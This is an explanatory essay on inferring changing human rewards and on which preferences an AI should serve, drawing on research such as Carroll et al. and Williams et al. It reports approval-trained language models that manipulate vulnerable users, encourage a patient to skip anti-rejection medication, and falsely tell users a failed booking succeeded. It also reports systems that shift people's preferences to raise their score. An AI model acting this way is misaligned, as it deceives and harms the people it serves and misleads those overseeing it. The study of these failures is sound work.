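If a demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, this reward explains any policy π, whatever values we choose for v before the final step. If we set v to 0 everywhere, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability under π. No behaviour could contradict such a model, and we can't use the rewards it assigns to past mornings to predict tomorrow's. Useful methods therefore restrict how the reward can change.

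It also makes sense to check whether a fixed reward can explain the behaviour. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, describes a test from economics. Suppose a tea costs 1 and a coffee costs 2, and a shopper buys one tea and two coffees for 5 when two teas and one coffee would have cost 4. The next month the prices swap, and she buys two teas and one coffee for 5, although her previous basket would now cost only 4. Each time, she rejected the other basket even though it was cheaper. If she always prefers more to less, no fixed utility function can explain both purchases. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, shows that a record of prices and purchases fits some fixed utility function of this kind exactly when it contains no such contradiction. A contradiction could mean that her tastes changed or that she chose carelessly,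 and her tastes could also have changed without producing one.

### Rewards that drift smoothly

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that motives such as thirst and fatigue change slowly compared with individual decisions. Their method, dynamic IRL, describes the reward as a weighted sum of a few *goal maps*:

Rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜ · u₁(s) + … + α_K,ₜ · u_K(s)

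Each map u gives a fixed number to every place. One map might reward being at a water source and another being at home. Only the weights α change, and they follow a random walk:

αₖ,ₜ = αₖ,ₜ₋₁ + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ².

In a grid of 25 squares over 50 time steps, an unrestricted reward has 1,250 unknown numbers. Using two goal maps reduces this to 150, because each map has 25 numbers and 50 weights. The algorithm starts from random values. It adjusts the maps to fit the recorded actions while holding the weights constant, then adjusts the weights while holding the maps constant, and repeats until the values settle.

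Ashwood and colleagues first tested this on 200 simulated runs through such a grid, in which water gradually became less attractive and home more so. The method accurately recovered both maps and both sets of weights. They then applied it to recordings of 20 mice exploring a 127-location maze in the dark for seven hours. For the ten mice that were thirsty and had a water port in the maze, the method found one map centred on the water and another centred on home. For the other ten, it found a map that the researchers interpreted as a motive to explore.

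The random walk gives sudden changes a low prior probability. In the simulation, σ² was 1/128, so changing a weight by 1 in a single step lowers the logarithm of its prior probability by 1² / (2σ²) = 64. The same change spread over twenty equal steps lowers it by only 3.2. So if the commuter discovers the river one morning and changes her route for good, dynamic IRL will tend to infer that her preferences had been shifting for some time. A larger σ² would reduce both penalties, but the one for the sudden change would still be twenty times as large.

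Dynamic IRL also uses the same weights at a given time step for every recorded run. If one mouse drinks after two minutes and another after five, the weights have to be a compromise between the two. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* that dynamic IRL therefore needs runs that are very similar or that someone has already sorted into groups.

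### Switching among a few rewards

An alternative is to assume that an animal has a few distinct rewards and switches between them. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) reports results from simulations and several animal datasets suggesting that abrupt switches describe changes of intention better than smooth variation does. In that method, the chance of a switch depends only on the current intention.

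The method of Ke and colleagues, called SWIRL, adds two kinds of dependence on history. At each step the animal is in a hidden mode z, such as seeking water or going home, and the model has two parts:

- The next mode has probability P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ), so a switch can depend on the animal's location as well as its present mode.
- The reward in each mode is a function of the last L states and the current action, so the animal can value a place differently depending on how it got there.

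A mouse that has just drunk and is still near the water will probably look for something else to do, while one far away may have been gone long enough to be thirsty again. Since nobody observes the modes, SWIRL estimates how likely each mode was at each step, infers a reward for each mode from the steps that probably belong to it, and repeats. Ke and colleagues found that SWIRL described two sets of animal data better than versions without dependence on history.

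SWIRL treats each sequence of L locations as a separate state, so the number of states grows exponentially with L. In the mouse maze, a history of two locations requires 127² = 16,129 states, and a history of three requires over two million. A reward machine could need far fewer if only certain events matter. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers such machines directly from an expert's behaviour. It assumes a fixed reward rule under which rewards depend on the past.

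Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network as the memory. Their method, PRISM, was published in May 2026. The network reads the run step by step and keeps a summary of what has happened so far. From this it assigns a weight f to each intention, and PRISM combines the weight with the observed action:

P(intention k at step t) ∝ fₖ · πₖ(aₜ | sₜ)

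Suppose that, given the commuter's day so far, there is a 30 per cent chance that she intends to collect her colleague. She then turns towards the station, which she would do 90 per cent of the time if she intended to collect him and 10 per cent of the time if she were going straight home. The probability that she intends to collect him rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79 per cent.

Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated agent that gives up its goal after too much frustration. Each encounter with a barrier raises the probability of giving up by 15 percentage points, to a maximum of 90%. PRISM explained new runs best, and its average error in the value of each state was 5.60 for the intention to give up, compared with 6.74 for a method that inferred one fixed reward. For the original goal, the fixed-reward method had the smaller error, at 2.06 compared with 2.40 for PRISM.

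They also used data from the ten thirsty mice, divided into 238 runs of 500 steps. The table gives the log-likelihood of runs held back for testing. The last column converts this to a typical probability for the action the mouse took, assuming the scores are natural logarithms per step. A mouse had four possible actions at each step.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
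| One fixed reward | −0.87 | 42% |
| SWIRL, remembering two locations | −0.73 | 48% |
| PRISM, three intentions | −0.65 | 52% |

Switching clearly helps to describe these mice, but PRISM's lead over SWIRL is harder to interpret. PRISM's network receives the action at each step before it assigns the weights for that step. If the score is calculated with those weights, it partly reflects information about the action that the model is supposed to predict. The score also kept improving as more intentions were added, reaching −0.52 with six, so it does not show how many intentions a mouse has. The researchers chose three intentions partly because the maze had two obvious destinations and partly to allow a comparison with SWIRL.

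Brain measurements can provide a more independent check on inferred rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the reward as random rather than changing over time. It reports a correlation of about 0.3 between the average rewards inferred from mice's spontaneous behaviour and measured levels of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. This suggests that the inferred rewards reflect something real, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation.

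Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They sorted the camera images into 2,048 groups, which served as states, and the movements into 32 actions. The log-likelihood rose from −2.52 with one reward to −1.17 with four. Without any labels, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and staying nearly still. But these are stages of one task. Someone who moves a cup to a shelf wants it on the shelf the whole time, so the result doesn't show that the operators changed their minds.

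These methods generally need a limited set of states, but sorting images into groups to create one loses some of the detail of a movement. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models freely moving mice without such a set, but could check its changing reward weights only in discrete environments.

### As few changes as possible

Shehab and colleagues do not specify in advance how the reward moves or how many rewards there are. One of their two methods looks for the explanation with the fewest changes:

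1. Start at the end of the record and find the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain.
2. Mark a switch at the point where that reward stops working, and start a new stretch there.
3. Continue backwards to the beginning.

They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of switches. The method does not count every change in behaviour as a change in reward, because people with a deadline may act differently as it approaches even if their goal stays the same.

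The proof assumes that the researcher knows the demonstrator's exact probability of taking each action in each state at each time. To test the effect of limited data, Shehab and colleagues simulated ten reward functions in a grid of 25 squares. Each reward function switched five times over 50 time steps. The agreement score in the table is 1 if the inferred periods match the true ones and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

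| Recorded runs | Switches found | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With less data the method misses real switches, which is at least a conservative error. But detecting them takes far more data than anyone could record from one person. At one run a day, even 200,000 runs would take more than 500 years. Pooling data from many people would help only if their rewards changed in the same way at the same times.

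Their other method, like dynamic IRL, combines a few shared maps with changing weights, but it does not assume a random walk. It looks for rewards that need as few maps as possible. Since that problem is hard to solve exactly, the method minimises the nuclear norm, a standard approximation.

The researchers tested whether the inferred rewards carried over to two new grids, one with barriers and one with sticky squares, where each action had an 80 per cent chance of failing to move the agent. The table gives the log-likelihood of an ideal agent's behaviour under each policy, so numbers closer to zero are better.

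| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| True changing reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Fewest shared maps | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, reused unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The new method came close to the true reward in both grids. The last two rows are relevant to Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. When the true reward was changing, copying the old policy worked better than inferring a fixed reward, even though the researchers gave the fixed-reward method the correct maps. Dynamic IRL did better than the old policy in one grid and worse in the other.

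This was a small simulation, and the comparison depends on what the demonstrator knows about her future. Shehab and colleagues assume that she foresees every change in her reward and plans for it, so someone who will lose interest in sailing next year would not buy a boat now. Dynamic IRL assumes that she plans as if her present reward will last forever, so she would buy the boat. If she loves sailing now but doesn't buy one, dynamic IRL may wrongly infer that she doesn't care for it. The simulated demonstrators had foresight, which may explain some of dynamic IRL's errors, although their reward weights followed the random walk that it assumes. Flint's engineer did not foresee that he would rather keep his wind monitor as a hobby, so dynamic IRL's assumption fits him better.

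### Following a reward that jumps

The methods so far analyse a finished record. An assistant that serves someone every day needs an estimate that it can update as she acts. Suppose that each observation x gives a noisy measurement of how much she likes the coast road. A simple estimate is

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + μ · (xₜ − mₜ),

where μ is the *step size*. If μ shrinks so that m is always the average of everything so far, the estimate becomes very accurate for a fixed reward but slow to notice a change. After 1,000 observations around 0, the true value jumps to 1. Twenty observations later, the average has reached only 0.02. With μ fixed at 0.1, it has reached 0.88. The price is that the estimate never settles down, because recent noise always affects it.

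Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, use a constant step size for the same reason in a more complicated setting. They observe learning algorithms that adjust their own settings, θ, to increase a reward R(θ). The observer works as follows:

1. Each time a learner moves, the observer uses the movement to estimate the slope of R at that point.
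2. The observer gives this slope more weight if the point is close to the observer's own current point.
3. The observer moves its own point uphill according to the weighted slope, and adds some random noise.

The noise makes the observer's point wander instead of stopping at a peak. If R stays the same, in the long run the point visits each position θ with frequency proportional to exp(βR(θ)), where β depends on the step sizes. The logarithm of these frequencies therefore gives the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant.

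Krishnamurthy and Yin also analyse a reward that jumps at random between several functions. If it jumps rarely compared with the observer's movements, the observer has time to learn each function before the next jump. If it jumps much faster, the observer can presumably recover only some average. The case where the reward and the observer change at the same rate is harder, and they prove that the observer's path then approaches a random process whose rule switches whenever the reward does. These results hold in the limit of very small steps. Krishnamurthy's 2025 monograph still lists an analysis for a finite number of observations as future work.

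He mainly applies the method to working out the goals of radars and other sensors that adapt to what they detect. A person's choices provide much less information than the movements of these algorithms. Seeing the commuter turn left shows which option she preferred, but not how quickly her reward would rise if the road were slightly quieter.

### Modelling how people change their minds

A model can describe past changes well but predict little about the next one. Suppose the commuter took the ring road for 100 mornings and then the coast road for 100. A random walk predicts that tomorrow's weights will be about the same as today's, with growing uncertainty after that. A switching model might estimate the chance of another switch at about 0.5 per cent a morning, based on one switch in 199 opportunities, but if it has just two rewards, it can only predict a return to the ring road. Neither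 model could predict that she would take up cycling when a colleague lent her a bicycle.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, try to learn what causes the changes. They represent a person's goal, preferences or beliefs about a robot by a set of numbers, θ, which changes with experience:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θ₀, x₀, …, xₜ₊₁, u₀, …, uₜ)

Here x is the state of the world and u is the person's action. A neural network learns f from demonstrations by maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions, assuming that the person chooses noisily but sensibly given her current θ. This would normally require solving a new reinforcement-learning problem every time θ changed. The researchers avoid that by assuming that the robot's dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic, which gives a direct formula for the person's policy.

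A robot with this model can also predict how its own actions will change what the person wants. In one simulation, a person guides a robot arm to put an object in one of three trays, without noticing that only one has room. The robot has this information, and each movement combines its commands equally with the person's. A robot that assumed a fixed goal resisted too weakly to change the person's mind and eventually stopped resisting. A robot that used the learned model pushed harder at the start, so the person adopted the right goal and needed less help later. It changed the person's goal without being told to, because doing so reduced the total penalty it was minimising for the task.

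The simulated people in these experiments followed learning rules that the researchers wrote. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that one could also describe such a person as having a fixed reward and changing subgoals, since she wanted to put the object somewhere suitable all along. They expect that robots will often lack a model of that higher-level goal.

The test of the method on real people covered only beliefs about how a robot moves. Twelve people provided the training data, and ten others used hand gestures in the test to steer a robot arm that drifted to one side. Participants gave commands closer to the ideal ones when the robot actively taught them about the drift than when they learned alone (p = 0.001). This supports the idea that a robot can learn how people's beliefs change and speed up that change. It provides no direct evidence about changes in what people want, which may follow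 less regular rules because there is often no correct answer for people to converge on.

These models also provide no way to judge whether a change was for the better. The random walk in dynamic IRL treats an increase in someone's taste for gambling the same as a decrease of equal size. In the tray experiment, the researchers stipulated that the robot knew the right goal. If the robot had been wrong about which tray had room, it could have used the same model of the person to steer her away from the right tray.

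## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve

If the methods for estimating changing rewards worked perfectly, an AI system would know what the commuter wants today and what she would want on any later day, whatever happened to her in between. Its designers would still have to decide which preferences it should satisfy when her present ones conflict with her later ones. If the system can affect what she comes to want, some choices would reward it for changing her preferences.

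### An app that changes its listener

Suppose an app chooses what the commuter listens to on her drive. Each day of her usual music is worth 2 to her, so three days are worth 6. The app could instead spend the first day getting her hooked on an angry political phone-in, which is worth 0 to her that day. By the second day she is a devoted fan, so phone-ins on the second and third days are worth 10 each by her new preferences, but −5 each by her original ones.

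| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Phone-in, scored by her preferences on each day | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Phone-in, scored by her original preferences | 0 | −5 | −5 | −10 |

If the app maximises her satisfaction on each day, it should convert her, because 20 is more than 6. If it maximises her original preferences, it should leave her alone, because −10 is less than 6. The two rules lead to opposite actions even though we know every number in the table.

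Like the robot that steered a person towards a different tray, the app could change her preferences without anyone telling it to, because that raises its score. Russell warned in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system built only to satisfy people's future preferences will tend to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

### The dynamic-reward model

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, put the problem into a formal model. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds one element to the ordinary kind. This is θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition probabilities are

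T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so the AI's action a can change the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), which gives a value even to events that happen while she is in a different cognitive state. That is how the original commuter can have a view about the life of the converted one.

The two scores in the table are then

real-time reward: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

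initial reward: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀).

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function that the person could come to have. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, a step with conspiracy theories is worth −100 to him and a step without them is worth 10. One exposure makes him a believer, after which a step with them is worth 100 and a step without them is worth −100. Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. By this measure, leaving him alone is better over two steps (20 against 0), but converting him is better over three (100 against 30).

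A defender of real-time reward could say that these numbers must be wrong. If Bob really hated the idea of becoming a believer, he would give his conversion a value so low that no number of happy years afterwards could make up for it. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could raise his numbers in response, and each self would keep adjusting his numbers to outweigh the other's. They also point out that philosophers and economists dispute whether the values of one person's different selves can be compared.

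Adding θ to the state, as we added promises and yesterday's drink, doesn't avoid the problem. A single reward function could then give phone-ins a value of 10 when she is a fan and −5 when she isn't, but this is real-time reward, which favours converting her. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the state includes the full history, designers can write any rule for scoring a whole sequence of events as an ordinary reward function, but this doesn't help them choose the rule.

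### How far ahead the system looks

An app that plans for only one day will leave the commuter alone, because music is worth 2 and the day of persuasion is worth 0. If it plans for two days, it will convert her, because converting her is worth 10 in total and leaving her alone is worth 4. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and the change between them is certain and permanent. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will make the change once it plans far enough ahead. A one-off loss of reward during persuasion only means that the system must plan further ahead before this happens.

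A recommender system that optimises only for the next click will also recommend clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. Optimising over a longer period may avoid this, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

To say that an AI system influenced someone, we also need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues compare how the person's preferences change under the system's policy with how they would change if the system did nothing. Doing nothing is hard to define for a news feed, which has to show something. In the clickbait example they treated ordinary news as the default, a choice they admit was somewhat arbitrary.

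Existing methods use one of these scores, whether or not anyone chose it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use real-time reward, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. IRL is usually closest to initial reward, because the demonstrations come first and the agent then maximises the inferred reward for as long as it runs. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from a client who currently approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would encourage those habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Inferring his reward again every month might not help, because if the chatbot has kept him from changing, he will express the same preferences each time.

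When people rate a language model's answer after reading it, the score is closer to *final reward*, in which everything is evaluated by the person's preferences at the end. This gives the model an even stronger incentive to change people's preferences in its favour.

### What models learn from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn to influence people when approval is the reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and these users rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst.

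In one of the four settings, a user who was unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time asked the model for advice, acted, and then kept talking to it. The researchers wrote the simulation so that the harmful action felt good and could lead to higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. For example, a transplant patient asked whether he could skip a dose of his anti-rejection drug. The trained model suggested that he give himself a little break. When he skipped the dose and said he felt free, the model congratulated him. As in the phone-in example, changing the person early brought more reward later. The model learned this kind of behaviour within a few rounds.

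In a second setting, users talked about personal problems, and only 2 per cent would reward the model for encouraging harmful desires. Given notes on each user's history, the model learned to encourage these vulnerable users while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between it and the original model.

Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In another setting, the model was supposed to make bookings with a tool that failed. Without the filter, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk them out of booking, which avoided a bad rating by making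 them want the booking less. For example, when one user wanted a pass for a film festival but wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring, the model agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film first.

The researchers built the weaknesses into the simulated users, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from approval but not how often real people would teach it the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority of users with such weaknesses would be enough to teach it, and the 2 per cent result supports them as long as the model can identify those users.

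Ratings from real people contain a weaker signal. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people had chosen between AI answers. They used a language model to grade how far each answer validated what the user had said. In one dataset, the preferred answer was more validating in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less validating in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. In the other two, the gap was 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple account in which human feedback teaches models to flatter.

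The effect was larger when a model had information about the user. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A long analytical text in the same place lowered the rate slightly, so the length of the input doesn't explain the increase. This matters for any assistant that infers and stores a person's preferences, as one based on IRL would.

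Agreeing with someone is also different from changing what they want. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models from seven families agreed with a wrong opinion 63.7 per cent of the time on average when a user simply stated it, but adds that how such agreement shapes people's beliefs remains unclear. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a personalised system could gradually shift its users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions, but does not measure this effect. There is good evidence that approval can reward an AI for influencing people, but it comes mainly from simulations, and none of these experiments followed real people to see whether their preferences changed permanently.

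### The same numbers for an education

The example of a twelve-year-old boy makes it less obvious that the app should go by the commuter's original preferences. The boy values each school term of computer games at 2. A teacher could get him to learn the cello instead. The first term of cello is worth 0 to him. By the second term he has come to love music, and the next two terms are worth 10 each by his new preferences but −5 each by his original ones.

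If we score the cello lessons by his original preferences, the same rule that protected the commuter from the phone-in, they are worth −10 and the games are worth 6, so the teacher should not give him the lessons. But he will be glad of them later, and many people would say that schools exist partly to offer this kind of education.

Carroll and colleagues use a similar pair of examples. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and would object. Her numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. If we think the trainer should nudge Diana and the other system should leave Bob alone, no rule that uses only these numbers can be right about both.

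One could reply that the numbers are incomplete. Perhaps Bob's conversion involved deception, or Diana had always wanted to be fitter, and a complete reward function would include this. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that anyone could get people to state everything relevant as a reward. Another possible reply is that the lessons changed only the boy's beliefs about what he enjoys, and not his reward. This may be true of him, but a phone-in fan could say the same about herself.

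### Eight rules compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring an AI system's behaviour. The table applies each rule to the commuter, assuming the app's only options are to play music throughout or to convert her.

| Rule | Which preferences count | Verdict on the phone-in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers on each day | Convert her, 20 to 6 | Rewards profitable changes to the person |
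| Final reward | Hers on the last day | Convert her, 20 to 6 | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Hers on the first day | Leave her alone, 6 to −10 | Can stop her from changing her mind |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Leave her alone, 6 to −10 | Gives up on helping her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers on each day, but the AI must not alter their course | Leave her alone | May permit almost nothing |
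| Myopic reward | Hers today, ignoring later days | Leave her alone, 2 to 0 | Misses long-term costs such as lost trust |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers pick | Depends on the set | The designers have to decide who is right |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may lose | Leave her alone | Often permits only inaction |

The last rule is the researchers' own attempt to allow good influence without defining it. A policy passes if it scores at least as well as the AI doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Of the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other beats under one reward function without doing worse under another. The phone-in fails because the commuter's original self would lose 16. If each day of it were worth 3 to her original self instead of −5, it would pass, because her original self would lose nothing by the change and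 the fan would gain.

All eight verdicts are the same for the boy and the cello as for the phone-in. The designers could privilege the commuter's original self and the boy's future self as a musician, but only because they had already decided which change was good.

Scoring an AI system by a person's original preferences doesn't even reliably prevent it from influencing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. If he became one, he would hate it. An AI system that serves his original ambition would persuade him to write poetry and to continue, even though each step is worth −10 by his new preferences. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can satisfy his original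 wish by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, which is perfect by his original preferences, but he now values the situation at −5.

The researchers judged what each rule would do in five examples. Leaving aside the rule that picks one self by hand, only the constrained rule and ParetoUD never chose an action they considered clearly undesirable, and both left Diana on the couch. They conclude that designers face a difficult trade-off. A cautious system will add value only where nobody could object and will often do nothing. A bolder one needs someone to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, and will cause harm if that judgement is wrong. The examples are very small and use numbers the researchers chose themselves, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would fail in practice.

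### Giving every self a say

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person's past, present and future selves should all count in her decisions, each with some weight. Suppose the original commuter has weight w and the fan has weight 1 − w, and that music would be worth nothing to the fan. The scores are

phone-in: −10w + 20(1 − w) = 20 − 30w

music: 6w.

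The phone-in wins if w is less than 20/36, or about 0.56. With equal weights it wins by 5 to 3. An app that gives more weight to the original commuter will leave her alone. A teacher could give more weight to the future musician on the grounds that children's preferences are less settled than adults'. This flexibility is an advantage over a rule that always favours the same self.

Weighing the preferences of different selves works less well when the party doing the weighing can also change those selves. If the app made the commuter such a fervent fan that each phone-in was worth 20 to her, the phone-in would win for any w below 0.71, so the app would gain by making her new preferences as strong as possible. The app can also affect which selves exist, and so whose preferences count. Suppose each day's self judges all three days and has an equal say. If the app plays music, all three selves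 give the result a value of 6. If it converts her, one self gives −10 and two give 20, for a higher average of 10.

Pettigrew was writing about people who make choices for themselves. Someone who decides how much her future self should count uses her own judgement, but an AI system that uses such weights has to get them from somebody. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this problem, and also object that adding up separate selves ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person and not a series of moments.

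### Judging the way preferences change

All these rules compare a person's preferences at different times. Another approach is to ask how she came to have them. In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests that machines could learn people's preferences about the processes that change their preferences. The commuter might be happy for travel or a friend to change her taste in music, but object to an app changing her taste to raise its own score. Her preferences about such processes could distinguish the cello from the phone-in without anyone having to say whether her old or new self was right.

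The model of Carroll and colleagues can represent such wishes only indirectly, and they suggest extending it so that a reward function can also evaluate a change to another reward function. Suppose the commuter assigns −20 to a change she hasn't agreed to. Over three days, converting her is worth 20 − 20 = 0 by real-time reward, so the app leaves her alone. Over four days, it is worth 30 − 20 = 10, compared with 8 for music, so the app converts her. Her objection would have to work as a veto, not as a penalty that later enjoyment can outweigh. Even then, her views about acceptable change can change too, and once she is a fan she may be delighted with how the app converted her.

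Flint also wants an AI system to be based on more than the preferences that someone has at a particular time. He wrote that it should help align the person's intentions and its own with something bigger than either. In the discussion under his post, he explained that by "bigger" he meant prior, and that the system should be based on whatever generates a person's intentions over time. He thinks people want AI systems that they can modify later because they believe that humans slowly bring their intentions closer to what is actually good, though he doesn't claim to know that this belief is true. A system of this kind would help the builder of the wind monitor test prototypes and learn from paragliders, and would not hold him to his first plan.

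Flint's proposal fits the way people work on open-ended projects better than any of the eight rules does, but it is hard to say what belongs to the process that generates intentions. Flint argues that we can't expect to find all of it inside a person's head, because the outside world constantly affects what happens there. The app is part of that world too, so if everything that shapes the commuter's intentions counts, the app's first day of persuasion does as well. If we exclude the influence of AI, the proposal comes close to the natural shifts rule, and the system can't teach anyone anything. The proposal therefore needs some way to tell good influences from bad ones.

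### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role instead of treating a person's preferences as its target. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the norms of a good assistant. They accept that a system can sometimes aim at what someone would want if she knew more or had thought harder. But when her values really change, through drift, choice or a transformative experience, the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones.

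Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, or that what she wants in one situation carries over to another. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without deciding which option is best. If a passing request conflicts with her values, it gives priority to her values. It lets those values grow and change in acceptable ways without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people's interests.

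In the commuter's car, an assistant like this would not try to get her hooked on the phone-in, however much she would enjoy it afterwards. If she asked about cello lessons, it would tell her what they involve, including that the first few months may be dull, and let her decide. It would still have to infer what she wants, and IRL could help with that, but it would use the inferred reward as information instead of maximising it.

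The proposal is to look for an acceptable policy rather than an optimal one. Carroll and colleagues give some reason to think that this is achievable. They note that people manage to help friends whose preferences change, in ways that most of us accept, without any theory of which preferences should count. However, someone still has to make the hard judgement about which ways of changing a person's values are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this to society.

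They see a practical route in existing methods. When raters compare a language model's answers, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they personally want. Developers could therefore train assistants on people's judgements of what good assistance is. An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. They searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make an automated judge favour flattery. The 20 included supportiveness and empathy, which most people would want in an assistant. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on grades from a judge. After 1,000 steps, instructions that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

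The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values most likely to cause trouble. Human judgements can also discourage flattery. When a user made a moral or personal claim that was wrong, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries in a project on diverse values disfavoured it by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the Chatbot Arena voters may have picked the answers they liked, while the annotators may have thought more explicitly about values.
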